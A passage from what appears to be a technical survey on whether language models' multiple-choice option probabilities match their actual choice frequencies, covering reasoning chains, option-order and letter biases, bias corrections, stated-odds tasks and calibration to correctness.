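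Suppose the renormalised first-token probabilities are 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B. If the model always writes A in its full reply, the top choices match, but A's frequency is 0.49 higher than its probability. If it instead writes A in 49% of sampled replies and B in 51%, the frequencies are within 0.02 of the probabilities, but the top choices can differ, and the question then counts as a complete mismatch.

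Their appendix tests higher temperatures. As the temperature rose, the mismatch and refusal rates fell, but the answers became less consistent. The lower mismatch rate could come partly from fewer refusals. It doesn't show that the probabilities predicted the choice frequencies better, because the test still counted matching answers.

### A follow-up on where to read the answer

In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared how stable the first token and the written answer were when the wording of a question changed. With greedy decoding and a prompt requesting a single letter, the two disagreed on MMLU at rates from 10.2% for Mistral 7B v0.2 to 56.8% for Google's Gemma 7B. Gemma's accuracy was 50.8% when measured by its written answers and 30.2% when measured by its first tokens.

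Llama 2 always began its replies with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the researchers also read the probabilities at Llama 2's second token and Gemma's third. The letters they got from these later positions were slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers. Skipping a fixed number of tokens works only if every reply opens the same way.

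To measure stability, they changed the wording of each question four times and calculated the entropy of the resulting answers. Entropy is zero if the answer never changes and rises as the answers spread out. When the changes were typing errors, Gemma's entropy was 0.60 for first-token answers and 0.40 for written answers. Mistral, which had the lowest mismatch rate, scored 0.32 for first-token answers and 0.34 for written ones. Written answers were therefore more stable mainly in models whose first token often didn't match the answer they wrote.

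This is a good reason to use written answers when studying what a model tells its users, but written answers do not measure confidence. Greedy decoding hides near-ties, so a model that gives the same written answer to four versions of a question may have been close to choosing another option each time.

The text accuracies are somewhat uncertain. For Llama 2 7B, both 2024 papers report a mismatch rate of 51.4% and a first-token accuracy of 34.9%, but one gives a text accuracy of 41.0% and the other 43.1%, so a difference of one or two points between such studies deserves little weight.

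### Newer chat models

The 2024 rates are for models that are now several generations old. For Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models, the result depends heavily on the prompt, as two tasks from Guo, Zhang and colleagues show.

In the first task, three Qwen3 models answered ordinary multiple-choice questions about 240 passages, using short notes on each one. The most probable letter matched the greedy written answer whenever the software could extract one. This result was a by-product of a study on forecasting, and it covers one family of models and one kind of question.

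By contrast, in the forecasting task described earlier, the same three models almost always answered the quoted question first. In 61 to 63 of the 64 replies, they then gave a permitted forecast within the first 16 tokens.

Newer models may follow formatting instructions better than Llama 2 did, but a low mismatch rate with one prompt is weak evidence that the rate will be low with another. A researcher can check each prompt with little effort by comparing the most probable letter with the written answer on a few hundred questions.

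### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a model samples ten chains for one question. Seven end in A and three end in B, and just before each answer the model gives the option it is about to write a probability of 0.99. If the remaining 0.01 goes to the other option, the estimated chance of choosing A is

$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.696$$

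The choice frequency of A is therefore about 0.70, although A's final probability was not close to 0.70 in any chain. Each final probability applies only to the reasoning that came before it.

The average has to include A's probability in the three chains that chose B. Averaging the probability of whichever answer each chain chose would give 0.99 instead.

Ten chains also leave a lot of uncertainty. If seven of the ten end in A, a 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. In this example, where the model is nearly certain of its answer at the end of each chain, averaging probabilities instead of counting answers reduces the number of chains needed for a given precision by only about 5%. If the final probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 instead, averaging would need about a third as many chains as counting. Most of the chance variation usually comes from which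 chain the model writes, and only sampling more chains reduces it.

Generating one greedy chain does not solve the problem either. Suppose a model has seven possible chains that lead to A, each with probability 0.1, and one that leads to B with probability 0.3. The most probable chain ends in B, but the model chooses A in 70% of sampled runs.

In the same example, rescaling the chains gives a different result from rescaling the answers. Squaring the probability of each complete chain and renormalising gives B a 56% chance, because B's probability is concentrated in one chain. Squaring the total probability of each answer and renormalising instead gives A an 84% chance. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* rescales the answers, so an option benefits from its total probability across all chains.

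In a related argument, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is inadequate evidence of what influenced a model's decision, because the model defines a distribution over many possible chains. They keep the beginning of a chain, sample new continuations, and see how the outcomes change. In their decision-making tasks, editing a chain by hand had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. The formula suggests one reason for caution about edited chains. An edited chain can show what the model would choose after a given text, $P(a \mid Q, s)$, but if the model almost never writes that text, the text contributes almost nothing to the choice frequency.

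### How the answer settles during reasoning

Resampling can also track an option's chances while a chain unfolds. Let $p(a \mid s_{1:k})$ be the chance that the model will finally choose $a$, given the first $k$ tokens of its reasoning. This chance is an average over the possible next tokens $t$:

$$p(a \mid s_{1:k}) = \sum_t P(t \mid s_{1:k})\,p(a \mid s_{1:k}, t)$$

At the start of the example above, the probability of A is about 0.70. During the reasoning, it rises to 0.99 in some chains and falls to 0.01 in others, but its average over all chains stays the same. But the probability of the option the model eventually chooses must rise, from an average of about $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ at the start to 0.99 at the end. This rise would occur even if the reasoning were no better than a series of coin tosses, so it isn't evidence that reasoning has improved the answer.

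In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in sixteen open models on mathematics and science questions. For each question, they sampled one reasoning chain of up to 600 tokens, then sampled 16 continuations from its beginning, after every 16 tokens and from its end. The share of the 16 continuations that give answer $a$ estimates $p(a \mid s_{1:k})$ at that point. Before any reasoning, these shares are the model's choice frequencies.

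One of their measures is the effective number of remaining answers, which is $e$ raised to the entropy of the distribution. It is 1.84 for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and 1.06 for 0.99 and 0.01. Another measure is the point of commitment, after which one answer keeps a share of at least 0.8 until the end.

Instruction-tuned models had fewer answers in contention than their base versions, changed their leading answer less often and committed to an answer earlier. They were also more accurate. At higher temperatures, more answers stayed in contention and models committed later. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive because they did not isolate the effect of each part of the training.

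Chance explains some of the recorded movement. If a model's chances stayed at 50/50, two independent sets of 16 continuations would still differ by about 14 percentage points on average, and the leading answer could appear to change. This noise shrinks when one answer dominates, so the smaller movement in instruction-tuned models could partly reflect their more concentrated distributions. The main experiments also used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p threshold of 0.9, so the frequencies apply to those settings rather than to the model's unmodified probabilities.

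A small experiment with Qwen1.5 models, which predate reasoning training, compared resampling with a method that takes less compute. The experimenter generated chains of reasoning for three-option arithmetic questions and cut them off after each sentence. From each cut, the model either wrote ten new continuations at a temperature of 0.7 or had to answer immediately after the words "The answer is".

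When the original answer was correct, almost all the continuations reached it from any point in the chain, except in the smallest model. But when the model had to answer immediately, it did little better 60% to 80% of the way through than at the start. The immediate answer showed only what the model could work out from the text so far, not where its reasoning would probably lead. An option's probability in the middle of a chain can therefore be a poor estimate of how often the model will end up choosing it, even when the final answer is nearly certain.

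When the original answer was wrong, new continuations from early in the chain often corrected it, at least in the larger models. Continuations from later points usually repeated the mistake. A simple explanation may be that the chain contains an error, and only continuations that start before it can avoid it.

In newer reasoning models, the answer often appears well before the reasoning ends. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five such models on five benchmarks and looked for the earliest step at which a trial answer matched the final one. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. The paper treats this step as the point where the model has committed to its answer, but a trial answer might match by luck, or the model might change its answer and return to it later. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define commitment more strictly, requiring the answer to keep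 its lead to the end.

### Why the final probability says less after reasoning

Research on correctness gives further reasons to distrust the last token's probability. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on MMLU questions with two prompts, one asking for only a letter and the other asking for at least three steps of reasoning first. They recorded the probability of the letter each model selected.

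That probability rose in all seven models when they reasoned first. Accuracy rose too, but this cannot fully explain the increase, because the probability rose more for wrong answers than for correct ones. The next table gives the ECE, which here compares the selected option's probability with correctness. The last two columns include only the questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning first.

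| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, after reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
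| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, the error fell slightly for the two OpenAI models and rose for the other five. On questions where the answer stayed the same, the error rose for all seven models. Accuracy on those questions didn't change, so the increase must come from changes in the probabilities.

The final probability can still carry some information. In one example from Fu, Conde and colleagues, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong option and gave it 94%, while the probability after correct reasoning was typically above 99%. This gap of about five points is easy to overlook, and they offer it as an illustration rather than a general rule.

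In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) used models that answer questions about images to test an explanation for the increase. They argue that reasoning usually reaches a conclusion before the formal answer begins, and that the answer's probability then measures how well the answer fits the text the model has already written.

They compared two ways of ranking answers by reliability. One used the probability of the answer's tokens. The other sampled ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common one, which is the choice frequency of the model's favourite answer. Their main score, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, Qwen3-VL 8B gave these results:

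| Version and prompt | Score from token probability | Score from agreement over ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, answering directly | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Instruction-tuned, asked to reason | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Trained to reason | 0.011 | 0.767 |

For the version trained to reason, the final probability was almost useless for ranking answers, while the choice frequency was highly informative. This may be because, as in the seven-to-three example, the final probability can be 0.99 whichever option the model picks, and only repeated runs show that it often picks the other one.

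The pattern had exceptions. On a test of recognising dog and cat breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, the score from agreement fell from 0.525 to 0.264 when the model reasoned. On another benchmark, token probabilities kept some value in the model trained to reason, with a score of 0.357. Welch and colleagues call agreement robust under reasoning, which is fair for the harder questions but too strong for the breed test.

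To test their explanation, they took 3,900 questions that require outside knowledge, hid the model's answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning, and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Because the final answers stayed the same, a change in accuracy could not have caused the improvement. This is good evidence that stating the answer during the reasoning inflates its later probability, although the model would not normally write text full of blanks.

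### Reasoning about questions on which people disagree

Some questions have no single right answer, and a useful model might need to reproduce the spread of human opinion. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* using ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each item. In two of its three parts, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations.

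The study tested seven open reasoning models. It compared their option probabilities before and after the reasoning with the share of people who chose each answer. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the KL divergence but stays finite when an option has a probability of zero. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human shares in nearly all cases, including some where it reduced accuracy.

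The researchers then gave each model the reasoning written by the others. On MNLI, one of the sentence-comparison parts, the source of the reasoning explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy. It explained only 8.7% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched the human shares, while the model reading it explained 83.3%. Models that read the same reasoning chose nearly the same top answers but divided the remaining probability differently.

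Chen and colleagues also cut the reasoning into ten parts. The source of the reasoning explained 18.4% of the variation in accuracy on MNLI after seven parts, 65.2% after nine and 99.5% after all ten. They suggest that the conclusion stated at the end of the reasoning determines the top answer.

These percentages describe how the variation divides between the two causes, but some of that variation is small. When the models used their own reasoning on MNLI, their divergence from the human shares ranged only from 0.072 to 0.083, so the 83.3% is a share of a small difference between models.

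Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model decide on an answer but is a poor way to represent disagreement. Their evidence supports this for the probabilities that follow a given chain of reasoning, but how often the model chooses each answer across many chains could differ from those probabilities. Suppose 60% of people choose one answer and 40% choose another. A model might reach the first answer in 60% of its chains and the second in 40%, and give the answer it reached a probability of 0.99 every time. Each of these probabilities would look far too certain, but the model's repeated choices would match the human split exactly.

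## Testing for option order, letter preference and stated odds

A model's choices can match its probabilities exactly even if it ignores the text of the options. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.64 on every question, regardless of the text beside it. Sampled at a temperature of 1, it answers A in about 64% of runs, so the comparison shows no gap. The researcher has to move the options to reveal the problem, because repeating the same prompt keeps each text at the same letter and the same place in the list.

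### Permuting the options

The control has four steps:

1. Ask the question with the options in several orders, leaving the letters in their usual sequence.
2. In each order, record the option probabilities and sample the answers.
3. Convert the results from letters back to the texts they stood for.
4. Average each text's probability over the orders, and report the spread (the highest value minus the lowest) beside the average.

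The following model answers a question with two options, X and Y.

| Order | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Y first | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose one model gives option X a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, while a second model gives it 0.6 in both. The average is 0.6 for both models, but the spread between orders is 0.6 for the first and zero for the second. Checking the probabilities against the models' choices would not reveal this difference. In 200 runs of each order, the first model would choose X about 180 times in one order and about 60 times in the other, which matches its probabilities in each order and overall.

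As with reworded prompts, the probabilities and the choices must come from the same versions. Reading 0.9 from the first order but shuffling the options between runs would produce a gap of 0.3. Greedy decoding also distorts the average, because this model would always choose X when X comes first and never when X comes second, so its frequency of choosing X over both orders would be 0.5.

If only the model's choices are available, and not its probabilities, chance adds to the spread between orders. Even if the model chooses an answer with probability 0.6 under each of two orders, the frequencies measured over 200 runs per order will differ by about 4 percentage points on average.

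Four options have 24 possible orders and five have 120. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their beliefs as evidence arrives, uses only as many orders as there are options. It rotates the list one place at a time, so that each text appears once in each position. The justification assumes that every position adds a fixed amount to the probability of whatever text stands there:

$$P_j(o_i) = p(o_i) + \delta_{\sigma_j(i)}$$

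Here $p(o_i)$ is the probability of text $o_i$ without any order effect, $\sigma_j(i)$ is its position in rotation $j$, and $\delta$ is the offset for that position. The probabilities add up to one in every rotation, so the offsets add up to zero, and averaging a text's probability over the rotations gives $p(o_i)$. A position's offset is its average probability minus $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of options. In the example, the first position averages 0.8, so its offset is $0.8 - 0.5 = +0.3$.

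Fixed offsets are only an approximation, because a text with a probability of 0.95 cannot gain another 0.3. The average over rotations is still correct as an average, but it may differ from the probability the model would give the text if order had no effect.

### Letter preference and position preference

Rotating the option texts shows that something other than content affects the answer, but not whether it is the letter or the position, because D is always last. In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering from research papers, the system answered D on 22 of 50 questions, although the correct answers were probably spread almost evenly. The study re-asked each question in three orders and took a majority vote, which changed two answers on a separate set of questions, both to the correct option. This reduced the bias but did not show whether the letter or the position caused it.

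In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate preference for a letter from preference for a position in 20 models. For each letter, they measured recall, the share of questions the model gets right when that letter is the correct answer. Unequal recalls show that the model favours some letters or positions. They summarised this imbalance as the standard deviation of the recalls.

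They then made two changes to the prompt. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C and a letter no longer implied a position. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model select the text itself. The results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were:

| Prompt | Deviation on MMLU | Deviation on ARC | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual letters | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% |
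| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% |

The imbalance remained when letters no longer matched positions, but almost disappeared when the letters were removed. Zheng and colleagues concluded that letter preference was the main cause, while position preference was irregular and depended on the model and the task. For Llama 30B, though, a marked imbalance remained without the letters. For two Llama 2 models, removing the letters made the imbalance slightly worse on MMLU and on ARC, a set of science questions, perhaps because the letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

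This evidence is weaker for the open models than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because their scoring method changed along with the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters, they scored the open models on the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for length. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) also disputes the shuffling test, because the effect of shuffling varied widely between models. That study replaced the letters with shuffled rare symbols that have no natural order. The models still favoured particular symbols, and the size of the bias changed unpredictably.

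Nonsense questions offer a cleaner test because they have no right answer, so a consistent preference can hardly come from knowledge. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) used such questions and found that different models relied on the option's position, its label, the pattern of correct answers in the prompt's examples, or a mixture of these. On ordinary benchmarks, giving every option the same label and asking for the whole answer text cut the variance in accuracy between option orders to about a third of its original level, with little loss of accuracy.

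Counting how often a model chooses each letter over a whole test can't replace permuting the options, because a model may choose each of four letters 25% of the time and still change its answer whenever the options move. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises measures based on the correct labels for missing this, and proposes measuring how consistent the answers are across all orders.

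### Order effects in newer models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Zheng and colleagues' tests on more recent models. They placed the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, then C, then D, and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies. The figures below give that difference in percentage points for English questions, with no worked examples in the prompt.

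| Model | Direct answer | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger models and reasoning greatly reduce the effect, and that models trained to reason at length are nearly immune. Reasoning made no difference to GPT-5.2 on English questions, and its accuracy on Chinese questions still varied by 20.8 points with reasoning. The multiple-choice evidence on models that reason at length comes from two DeepSeek models.

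For logit calibration, the column for direct answers matters most, because researchers usually read option probabilities without letting the model reason first. The 8.1-point effect in DeepSeek-V4 is too large to ignore. The test may also miss some of the effect, because at temperature 0 it can't detect changes in probability that leave the top answer the same.

Including examples in the prompt can make the range much wider. When Qwen3 1.7B answered directly, the range rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points with five examples.

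### What a correction does to the comparison

Averaging over rotations requires one query per order. Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe, a method that needs fewer queries. They assume that the observed probability is proportional to a letter preference multiplied by a content preference. They rotate the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and estimate the letter preference from the average logarithm of each letter's probability. On the remaining questions, they divide each option's probability by the estimated preference for its letter and renormalise.

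Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, dispense with rotation. They take 100 questions on which each answer is correct equally often, and compute the mean log probability of each permitted answer. They then subtract these means from the log probabilities on the other questions:

$$\ell_i' = \ell_i - \bar{\ell}_i$$

A model that favours "No" has a higher mean for "No", so subtracting the mean lowers its score for "No". Unlike PriDe, the method needs an answer key to balance the 100 questions.

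Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They measured bias as the total variation distance between the answers the model gives over a whole dataset and an even split. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the correction had these effects:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (yes or no) | 59.0% | 87.9% | 0.410 | 0.009 |
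| SNLI (three options) | 49.0% | 54.4% | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 52.1% | 52.3% | 0.146 | 0.038 |
| MMLU, humanities | 52.5% | 51.8% | 0.125 | 0.064 |
| MMLU, social science | 69.7% | 69.4% | 0.038 | 0.078 |

The largest gain in Bhatt and Ivanova's comparison is on bAbI, a set of simple reading questions. The instruction-tuned version of the same model started at 86.6% and gained only 2.1 points. Bhatt and Ivanova say the method effectively eliminates bias, which fits the results on yes-or-no questions far better than those on MMLU, where accuracy hardly changed and the bias sometimes grew.

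The corrections also transferred poorly. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 22% of transfers between datasets and 10% of transfers between models or between prompts met this standard. Zheng and colleagues had found that the letter preferences they estimated carried over reasonably well between subjects, but they compared only four-option tests and set no such threshold. It is safer to estimate a correction on the same model, dataset and prompt it will be applied to.

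Correcting for letter preference changes what the probabilities describe, whether or not it affects accuracy. In the two-option example, PriDe's formula gives a preference of 0.821 for the first letter and 0.179 for the second. Dividing the model's probabilities by these values and renormalising gives X a probability of 0.663 in either order.

| | X first | Y first | Both orders equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
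| Choice frequency of X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average over orders | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Letter preference divided out | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.663 |

The uncorrected model still chooses X in 90% of runs when X comes first. Comparing those runs with a corrected probability would show a gap of 0.24 or 0.30, while the original probability shows no gap. The average over orders predicts the choices if the researcher shuffles the options evenly, but the PriDe figure does not predict them in any of the three columns. It estimates what the model would prefer without the letter effect, assuming that the two preferences multiply.

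A researcher can report both corrected and uncorrected probabilities, as long as they compare the uncorrected model's choices with the uncorrected probabilities. Testing the corrected probabilities against choices would require sampling those choices from the corrected distribution.

### When the prompt states the odds

Permuting the options shows whether an answer depends on their order, but on most questions nobody knows what the probabilities should have been. Some tests state the odds in the prompt. For example, if a bag holds 51 purple marbles and 98 white ones, the probability of drawing a purple one at random is 51/149, or 0.342. In these tests, the model is usually asked to reproduce such odds in its answer, though whether it should is the dispute about distribution estimation described earlier.

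Lovering and colleagues built three sets of problems. The largest has 165,000 problems about coloured objects, made by combining five sentence patterns, 300 pairs of numbers and 110 ordered pairs of colours. Another has word problems, such as working out which species of tree was struck by lightning, and the third has requests for a number drawn uniformly at random from a stated range. They tested eight open models in base and instruction-tuned versions, and four OpenAI models. In the prompts for the instruction-tuned models, they asked for probabilities that matched the numbers in the text.

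For each option, they added up the probabilities of its common spellings, with and without a capital letter or leading space. They did not renormalise. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, and the values in their worked example equal the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (\pi_i - p_i)^2}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the model's probability for option $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability implied by the prompt. In the example with 51 purple and 98 white marbles, GPT-4o mini gave purple a probability of 0.998, which puts its probabilities at a distance of 0.927 from the implied ones. At a temperature of 1, it would answer "purple" almost every time, so its choices would match its probabilities even though both are inconsistent with the marble counts.

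On the coloured objects, all 12 instruction-tuned models did worse than probabilities generated at random, which scored 0.27 (lower is better). The best model, GPT-3.5, scored 0.30, and GPT-4o scored 0.40. A fixed rule that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the more numerous colour scored 0.15.

The errors varied with the order of the colours and with which colours were named. GPT-4o mini often favoured the colour listed first, regardless of the numbers, while Llama 3.1 8B often favoured the second. GPT-4o mini tended to choose the first colour when white came second, but the more numerous colour when white came first.

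The word used for an option can strongly affect its probability. When Lovering and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a problem with 51 purple and 98 white marbles, it assigned purple a probability of 0.687. When they swapped the colours, so that 51 marbles were white and 98 were purple, it assigned 0.027 to white and 0.955 to purple. The colour with 51 marbles should have had 0.342 both times. Purple got the higher probability whether it came first or second, so a position preference alone cannot explain this pair of results. A test with stated odds therefore has to vary the words, their order and the numbers separately.

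Instruction tuning concentrated the probabilities. Across the eight open models, it lowered the entropy by an average of 0.50 bits on the coloured objects, 0.36 on the word problems and 1.19 on the number ranges. On the ranges, the most probable number should have had 23% on average, but it had 28% in the base models and 66% in the tuned ones.

The distances alone don't show this change clearly, because they fell for seven of the eight models on the coloured objects but rose for all eight on the number ranges. Option mass probably explains much of the difference. On the coloured objects, the base models placed only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, and the distance counts the missing probability as error. Tuning raised the option mass, which could reduce the distance even as the split between the colours became more extreme. On the ranges, the base models' option mass was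 already at least 82%, which left less room for this improvement.

### Stated odds in repeated choices

Newer models still fail to match stated odds when researchers count their answers. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. One was a coin flip with a 0.7 chance of heads, and most of the others were continuous. They sent 1,000 separate requests for each distribution at a temperature of 1 and used statistical tests with a 1% threshold. Ten of the 11 models failed on all 15 distributions.

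When a model wrote all 1,000 values in one reply, the median pass rate was 7% and the best was 40%. A model can compensate for earlier values in the same reply, but not across separate requests. With 1,000 answers, though, even a fairly small error can make a model fail a test.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found the same failure in Gemini and Qwen3 models, although they understood the distributions they were asked to follow. The models seemed to favour "up" when told to pick evenly from "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire".

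One remedy is to give the model an easier decision without changing the model itself. Xiao and colleagues adapted rejection sampling, in which one process proposes outcomes and another accepts or rejects them. To obtain 70% heads from a fair coin, the second process accepts every head and three of every seven tails. Half of the proposals are accepted heads and 21.4% are accepted tails, so heads make up 70% of the accepted outcomes. They put each proposed outcome in the prompt and had the model decide whether to accept it. This reduced the bias compared with asking for an outcome directly, even though the model still had to make a random decision about the tails.

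### Training models to follow stated odds

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* trained 12 models, with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a named distribution. It used 24 families of distributions for training and kept 12 others for testing.

The study compared two training methods. Suppose the target is the distribution from the earlier example, with 0.4 for 42 and 0.3 each for 13 and 17. If each digit is a token, the soft-target method trains the model to give "1" a probability of 0.6 and "4" a probability of 0.4 at the first position, then to divide its probability equally between "3" and "7" after "1". In general, after the text $s$, the target for the next token $v$ is

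$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s \text{ and then } v}{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s}$$

The hard-target method trains on complete answers sampled from the distribution, so about 40% of the examples contain 42. It used roughly ten times as many training updates, but when the number of updates was equal, the study found no statistically significant difference between the methods.

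Both reduced the error in sampled numbers by a median factor of two to four, including on the families held out of training. The improvement held under four rewordings of the request. Adjusting the temperature of the original models did not match it. Even with the best temperature chosen for each prompt after the fact, only the smallest Qwen3 model did better without training.

The benefits carried over less reliably to the study's quiz-writing test. The table shows how far the positions of the correct answers were from an even spread over A to D, measured by total variation distance.

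| Model | Original | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.284 | 0.184 | 0.190 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.166 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.284 | 0.315 | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.066 | 0.187 | 0.189 |

These figures cover only readable questions, and soft-target training reduced the number of those for seven models. The number fell sharply for GPT-OSS 20B, so its improvement partly reflects a smaller and possibly different set of questions.

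Eight of the 12 models had their best combined score on five general benchmarks without the training, and the clearest losses were in arithmetic. The study suggests that practice in writing short answers without reasoning may have made the models reason less. It also notes that when the odds are written down, ordinary random-number software is exact and uses less computation, so the training is most useful when a request only implies a distribution, as in "name a random city".

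This training changes the probabilities from which the software samples, which a correction applied afterwards does not. The trained model's uncorrected probabilities therefore still describe its own choices, under the same conditions as before, but they are not evidence of what the original model would choose.

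## Comparing the probabilities with correct answers

Most published calibration results for multiple-choice questions compare option probabilities with correct answers, partly because standard benchmarks come with an answer key and one reply per question is enough. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* used 642,210 replies, one for each combination of model, question and prompt wording. Measuring how often a model chooses each option, to within 5 percentage points, would take 385 runs per combination, or about 247 million replies in total.

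Most users care more about whether an answer is correct than about how often the model would repeat it. If the model's probabilities are calibrated to correctness, a user who accepts only answers with a probability above 0.9 can expect at most 10% of them to be wrong. Knowing that the model would repeat an answer in 90% of runs gives no such assurance.

### What a correctness result implies about choices

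Calibration to correctness does not determine how often a model chooses an option, because that also depends on the decoding rule. If the rule is known, though, the probabilities of a calibrated model predict its accuracy. Suppose a model gives the four options on every question probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, and each figure matches the share of those options that are correct. With greedy decoding, the model answers 64.4% of the questions correctly. With sampling at a temperature of 1, it chooses option $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that option is correct with probability $p_i$, so the expected accuracy is

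$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.48$$

The ECE is zero in both cases, since the probabilities are the same.

Studies usually calculate the ECE from the most probable option alone, while a comparison with choice frequencies covers every option. A model with an ECE of zero could still give far too much probability to its second most probable option and far too little to its third.

### Base models in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues provided much of the early evidence that base models can be calibrated to correctness. They tested models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from many contributors. They also used MMLU and three other question sets, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

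With lettered options and ten bins of equal size, the largest model's probabilities were close to the share of correct answers, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size in almost every test, and it was better with five worked examples in the prompt than with none. It was worse with BIG-bench's default layout, in which an option can be several tokens long, than with lettered options.

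Larger models were also more accurate, but Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-bench tasks.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU and made calibration for that option much worse. Even the 52B model chose it too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. This option is a harder test of a model's knowledge because the model has to recognise that all the other options are wrong, rather than only weigh the options against one another.

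The wording may explain part of this failure. In another test, Kadavath and colleagues showed the 52B model a question with one proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. Half of the proposed answers were correct. The model was well calibrated except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident. It could therefore judge an answer without seeing the alternatives.

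In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1 and recorded the share that were correct. They then trained the model to predict this share from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the 52B model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.864 for separating questions it usually got right from the rest. The predictions were much less accurate on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages, where the AUC was 0.606. Training on four kinds of task, including LAMBADA, raised the LAMBADA AUC to 0.853.

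A model can answer correctly in a high share of samples without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time.

They also briefly tested an assistant made by training the same base models on human preferences. Its calibration looked very poor, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. They cautioned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

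### Which part of instruction tuning causes overconfidence

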